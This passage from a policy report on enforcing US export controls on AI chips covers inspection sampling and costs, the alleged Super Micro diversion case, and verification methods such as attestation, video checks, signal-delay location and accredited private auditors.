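Suppose 10,000 of 1 million chips have been smuggled. To have a 90% chance of detecting at least one of them (p = 0.9), BIS would need 229 inspections per half-year if checking a smuggled chip always revealed the smuggling, and about 460 if it did so only half the time (d = 0.5). The table gives rounded numbers for the same p and number of smuggled chips.

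| Exported chips | Chance of exposing a smuggled chip (d) | Inspections per half-year | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 230 | 460 |
| 1 million | 0.5 | 460 | 920 |
| 6 million | 1 | 1,380 | 2,760 |
| 6 million | 0.5 | 2,760 | 5,520 |
| 10 million | 1 | 2,300 | 4,600 |
| 10 million | 0.5 | 4,600 | 9,200 |

Doubling the sample makes up for a weak inspection only if inspections fail independently, and they may not. If one smuggler has taken all 10,000 chips and can fake them well enough to pass every inspection, a thousand inspections will find no more than ten would, and BIS would have to improve the inspection itself.

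### Random or risk-based selection

BIS chooses shipments that look risky, which can catch smugglers far more efficiently than choosing at random. Suppose that buyers BIS considers risky own 100,000 of 1 million exported chips, and that all 10,000 smuggled chips come from this group. One in ten of the group's chips is then missing, so BIS needs only 22 random inspections within the group to have a 90 percent chance of finding a missing chip. If only half of the smuggled chips come from the group, BIS needs 45 inspections, about a fifth of the 229 it would need if it drew at random from all exported chips.

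If BIS checks only the buyers it considers risky and is wrong about who they are, it may find nothing and conclude that little smuggling is happening. Smugglers can also learn which buyers BIS trusts and try to buy through them. A purely random sample avoids both problems, but most of the inspections would be of large cloud companies that have little reason to smuggle.

As a compromise, CNAS suggests inspecting risky buyers more often than trusted ones. This works well as long as BIS still chooses inspections at random within each group and does some in every group. It can then weight the results to estimate how many chips are missing overall, and check whether the buyers it considers risky lose more chips.

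BIS could try a simpler version without a registry by picking some AI chip shipments at random from the export filings it already has. Officers would visit those addresses alongside the usual targets. These visits would reveal little about chips that the first foreign buyer has legitimately resold, but BIS could compare the results with those from the checks its specialists choose.

### What the program would cost

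CNAS puts the cost of the full program at about $11 million a year, nearly all of it fixed. Staff cost $9.9 million, at $300,000 per person for three people in a central office and one in each of 30 US Commercial Service offices abroad. A stock of 100 spare chips to lend to owners adds $800,000 a year, and cameras and scanners add $120,000. Each inspection costs only about $200 in shipping and staff time, so going from 500 a year to 5,000 raises the total from $10.9 million to $11.8 million. A pilot that used some of BIS's existing checks could cost less than $1 million.

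The estimate assumes that owners mail in their chips. If officers had to make a separate visit for each of the 2,760 chips, at about 140 visits per officer a year, the program would need about 20 full-time officers. They would need fewer visits than that, because several of the selected chips would often be in the same large data center. A staff of three also seems optimistic for running a registry of millions of chips that change hands, break and get lost. But even at twice the estimated cost, the program would take less than a fifth of BIS's current enforcement budget.

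Fist and Grunewald asked Congress for about $57 million a year in additional funding from fiscal 2025. Of this, $10 to $12 million was for the registry and inspections. The other $45 million or so was for modernizing BIS's enforcement technology, following recommendations by another think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

In their 2025 update, Grunewald and Fist supported the White House's full fiscal 2026 budget request for BIS, which they put at $313 million. The update's six main recommendations do not include random inspections. It keeps the idea behind the registry by proposing a rule that companies notify BIS whenever they export, re-export or transfer ownership of a controlled chip, which BIS could introduce under its existing powers. Grunewald and Fist also want chip designers to add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China, and they suggest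 that BIS require this proof periodically as a condition of the export license. That would test every participating chip instead of a sample, and BIS could send its officers to owners who fail to provide proof.

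## Making sure the inspected chips are real, and who could inspect them

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to send servers with Nvidia chips to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that the conspirators had many of them shipped on to China in unmarked boxes. At least $510 million worth allegedly went in a few weeks of spring 2025. At about $50,000 per chip, the price in the Malaysian case described earlier, those servers held roughly 10,000 chips, which CNAS would count as large-scale smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000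 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025. If all of Company-1's servers went there, this one customer would account for around a tenth of that total.

To hide the missing servers, the conspirators allegedly filled rented warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, or non-working replicas. Super Micro's own staff were shown some of these when they audited Company-1 in August 2025. When a Commerce Department officer came for a post-shipment verification in December, the conspirators allegedly reused some of the same replicas. Surveillance cameras had recorded two men using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. One of the two, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, then made false statements to the officer, according to the indictment as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

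The Department of Justice calls this an attempt to pass the inspection but doesn't say whether it worked. The charges came about three months later, but they don't show that the officer spotted the replicas, because investigators also had the camera footage and the men's messages to each other.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. A judge is due to sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third man, Ruei-Tsang Chang, has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial has reportedly moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). The allegations against Liaw and Chang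 remain unproven. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the men deceived it too.

### What an inspector should test

Avellar and Grunewald, whose paper IAPS first published in August 2026, use the case to work out how an inspection should go. Before the visit, the company sends the inspector its export license, a list of serial numbers, a map of the server racks, and its shipping and receiving logs. It also sends the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspector, and the inspector checks these on arrival. They include this check because one of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

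The inspector also needs the exporter's records to notice missing chips, since a dishonest buyer can leave them off its own list. Even a rough total can help. If a company has bought far more chips than its building could house, some of them are probably elsewhere. Company-1's buyers seem to have anticipated this check. Chang allegedly helped to produce false leases to suggest that it had enough data center space, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment.

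Comparing serial numbers with the exporter's list will catch a buyer who has borrowed someone else's servers, but not one who has put the right labels on replicas. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check the labels for signs of tampering and test whether the equipment runs. Their strongest test, which takes more time, is attestation, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity cryptographically.

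Attestation works because each advanced AI chip contains its own secret key. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector's software checks the signature against the manufacturer's record for that chip. An empty box with a sticker can't produce a valid signature, but a more elaborate replica could in principle send the number over the internet to the real chip in China and return its signature. The inspector should therefore disconnect the server from outside networks before the test.

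The inspector doesn't have to start every server. If every server in a warehouse is a replica, starting any one of them will expose the fraud. If one in ten is a replica, the inspector needs to start about 22 randomly chosen servers for a 90 percent chance of finding one. An inspector with five or six checks to make that day won't have time for this, and a warehouse may not have the power and cooling to run even one server. The inspector could instead choose a few boxes and go with them to a working data center. The inspector could also reasonably ask why the servers are in boxes at all, since AI chips earn nothing in storage and lose value as newer models come out.

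### Checking chips without a visit

Avellar and Grunewald describe several substitutes for a visit. They rate video as moderately effective and the other two methods in the table as highly effective, the same as a visit, again without testing them.

| Method | What it shows | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live video | Equipment with the right labels is in the room | Cameras and staff time, but no travel | Good replicas, faked video |
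| Return of chosen chips | The owner can produce a particular chip within a day or two | Shipping, plus secure storage and trained staff at US posts | Chips outside the sample, who uses the chips |
| Signal delay | A running chip is within a certain distance of a known server | Under $1 million for the chips' built-in software, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year | Chips in transit or storage, who uses the chips |

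An inspector can watch a data center over live video, using either fixed cameras or a camera that an employee carries around at the inspector's direction. A dishonest company might play a recording or use AI to generate fake video in real time. To make this harder, the inspector can ask the employee to hold up a code or open a particular server. Fixed cameras can be placed in view of one another, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on another. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses cameras in tamper-indicating housings to monitor nuclear material, but that camera model isn't sold commercially.

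Video would probably be easier to fool than an officer in the room, who can lift a server, pull at its parts and examine the stickers. It also shows only the places where the company agrees to point a camera. Avellar and Grunewald note that the IAEA missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s partly because it relied heavily on inspecting individual facilities.

Return requests, the method behind the CNAS sampling plan, would let inspectors examine the chip itself. Avellar and Grunewald would give owners 24 to 48 hours to send the chosen chips to a US post by an established carrier such as FedEx or DHL. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from China first. Return requests also work for chips in storage, unlike signal delay. But the staff who receive the chips would need training to recognize a replica, or a real chip that carries another chip's serial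 number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

Owners may object to taking chips out of working servers. Fist and Grunewald argued in 2023 that this would be a small burden because owners already replace 10 to 100 times as many failed chips as BIS would ask to inspect. Newer data put the ratio at about nine. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where about 0.45 percent needed replacing each year, or nine in every 2,000. The CNAS plan calls for one inspection per 2,000 chips. The true failure rate could be quite different, since the study's rate amounts to only about five chips a year and other data centers may run their chips harder.

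One extra swap for every nine still seems a modest burden. A low failure rate would also help BIS notice a buyer who blamed many missing chips on failures, because a million chips would need about 4,500 replacements a year, rather than the 50,000 that follow from CNAS's estimate.

### Location from signal delay

A chip can also help to prove where it is by answering a message quickly. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures how long the round trip took. If the signal travels at speed v and the round trip takes time t, the distance d to the chip can be no more than

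d = v × t / 2

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is therefore at most 1,000 kilometers away, which rules out mainland China. The real distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours and equipment along the way adds delay.

Adding delay only makes a chip look farther away, so someone hiding its location can spoil the test this way but can't produce a false pass. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that a smuggler could use a fast private line to make a distant chip seem near. This should work only if the verifier assumes ordinary internet speeds, since no cable can exceed the physical limit on signal speed. But if the verifier relies on that limit, the landmark servers must be close to the data centers, or correctly declared chips with slow connections will fail. Avellar and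 Grunewald recommend a dense network of these servers near high-risk countries. An attacker who takes control of a landmark server could still falsify its measurements.

The method can't locate a chip until someone installs it and connects it to a network. Company-1's servers were supposedly in a warehouse, where they could not have responded to a location check. BIS could partly address this by setting a deadline for new chips to come online at their registered site and treating a missed deadline as grounds for a visit. Avellar and Grunewald would similarly combine methods, using signal delay for continuous monitoring, video for periodic checks, and visits for high-risk exports or anything suspicious.

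Engineers have built a rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing software that locates chips by measuring communication delays to its own servers, reportedly starting with its Blackwell chips. The software is opt-in, so it can help an honest owner prove where its chips are, but a smuggler can decline to use it.

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill from May 2025, would require some form of verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the department could choose "periodic" on-site audits instead of signal-based location checks. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic audits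 need not be random or at short notice, which gives companies time to move incriminating equipment. This is a good objection, since Super Micro's audit of August 2025 might well have met the bill's definition.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, but its own software project also suggests that tracking is feasible. In mid-November 2026, the bill was one of three on chip security that Congress was considering for its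 annual defense bill. Rehman expected the final text in December.

### Who could inspect

BIS officers have no commercial interest in the result of a check, and their own agency can act on it. But there are few of them, and even if Congress pays for more, they will still need the host country's consent.

Exporters could do more of the inspecting. They know the hardware, they can write a right to inspect into the sales contract, and they can refuse to sell to a customer who won't agree to inspections. But an exporter that finds a violation may lose a large customer. In the Super Micro case, the compliance staff reportedly became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew, put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted, and Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. If this is true, the compliance staff were right to be suspicious, but the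 company's sales side got around them.

Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026 for allegedly helping to forge documents that hid illegal exports of AI servers to China. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) reports that they include a senior Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees. Visits by exporters are still useful because they cost BIS nothing and make fraud more work, but BIS shouldn't accept them in place of an independent check.

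CNAS suggested in 2023 that partner governments could help with inspections. They may have powers that visiting US officers lack, such as entering a building without the owner's consent or demanding a company's books. The arrests in Singapore and the indictments in Taiwan show that some governments will use such powers. But both cases concern alleged false statements or documents, and a government may be less willing or able to act when a company has broken only US rules. Some governments also want the data centers that strict inspections might drive away.

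*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a March 2026 IAPS paper by Onni Aarne and Grunewald, proposes that BIS accredit and supervise private auditing firms. An importer of AI chips would have to hire one of these auditors, which would make random visits, count the servers and examine a few more closely. Applicants could include accounting firms, testing and inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, manufacturers, and new firms set up for the purpose. BIS would approve each auditor's plan and could penalize an auditor that didn't carry it out.

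By one estimate, 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of any given chip within six months, if auditors visit large sites more often. This is a more demanding goal than the CNAS sample's, which is to find at least one of 10,000 missing chips. For the resulting 420 visits to reach 95 percent of a million chips, the average site visited would have to hold about 2,300 chips. That may be realistic for large data centers, but it leaves out most of the small buyers through whom shell companies operate. If the average site visited held 100 chips, the same number of visits would reach at most about 4 percent of the million chips.

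Audits would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or about 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase price. This is roughly $3,000 per visit. Aarne and Grunewald consider the cost an upper bound because auditors would compete to find cheaper methods, but $3,000 seems low for a visit that includes travel, unpacking servers and running attestation on a sample. Even at ten times the price, audits would cost $25 per chip per year, which is trivial for a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. BIS would need an estimated 6 to 14 full-time staff to run the program, though Aarne and Grunewald call that estimate highly uncertain. For the 6 million exported chips estimated earlier, auditors would make about 5,000 visits a year, almost three times as many checks as BIS made for all controlled goods in fiscal 2025.

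The main weakness is that the importer chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that follows its approved plan but doesn't look very hard may win more business than a stricter one. BIS could reduce this problem by assigning auditors itself, or by sending its own officers to repeat some inspections without warning. It would also have to punish auditors for missing obvious fraud, not just for skipping visits.

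Private auditors would have no power to enter a foreign data center, so they would need the importer's agreement. BIS could get that agreement by making audits a condition of the export license, which it can now do for most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and the other countries under the November 2026 rule. A host government that dislikes visits by US officials may also dislike visits by a private firm that reports to them, and cloud companies may not want outsiders near their customers' equipment. Signal delay is the least intrusive method in this respect because nobody has to enter the building.

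BIS could also waive some license requirements in return for monitoring. In one version of Aarne and Grunewald's plan, exports that would otherwise need an individual license could go without one if an accredited auditor monitors them. BIS could make the same offer for chips with built-in location verification. Honest buyers would have a reason to accept the checks because they would get their chips faster, and BIS could spend more time on other exports. But BIS would lose the chance to examine each buyer before the chips ship, so the exemption should depend on safeguards that have survived serious attempts to defeat them.
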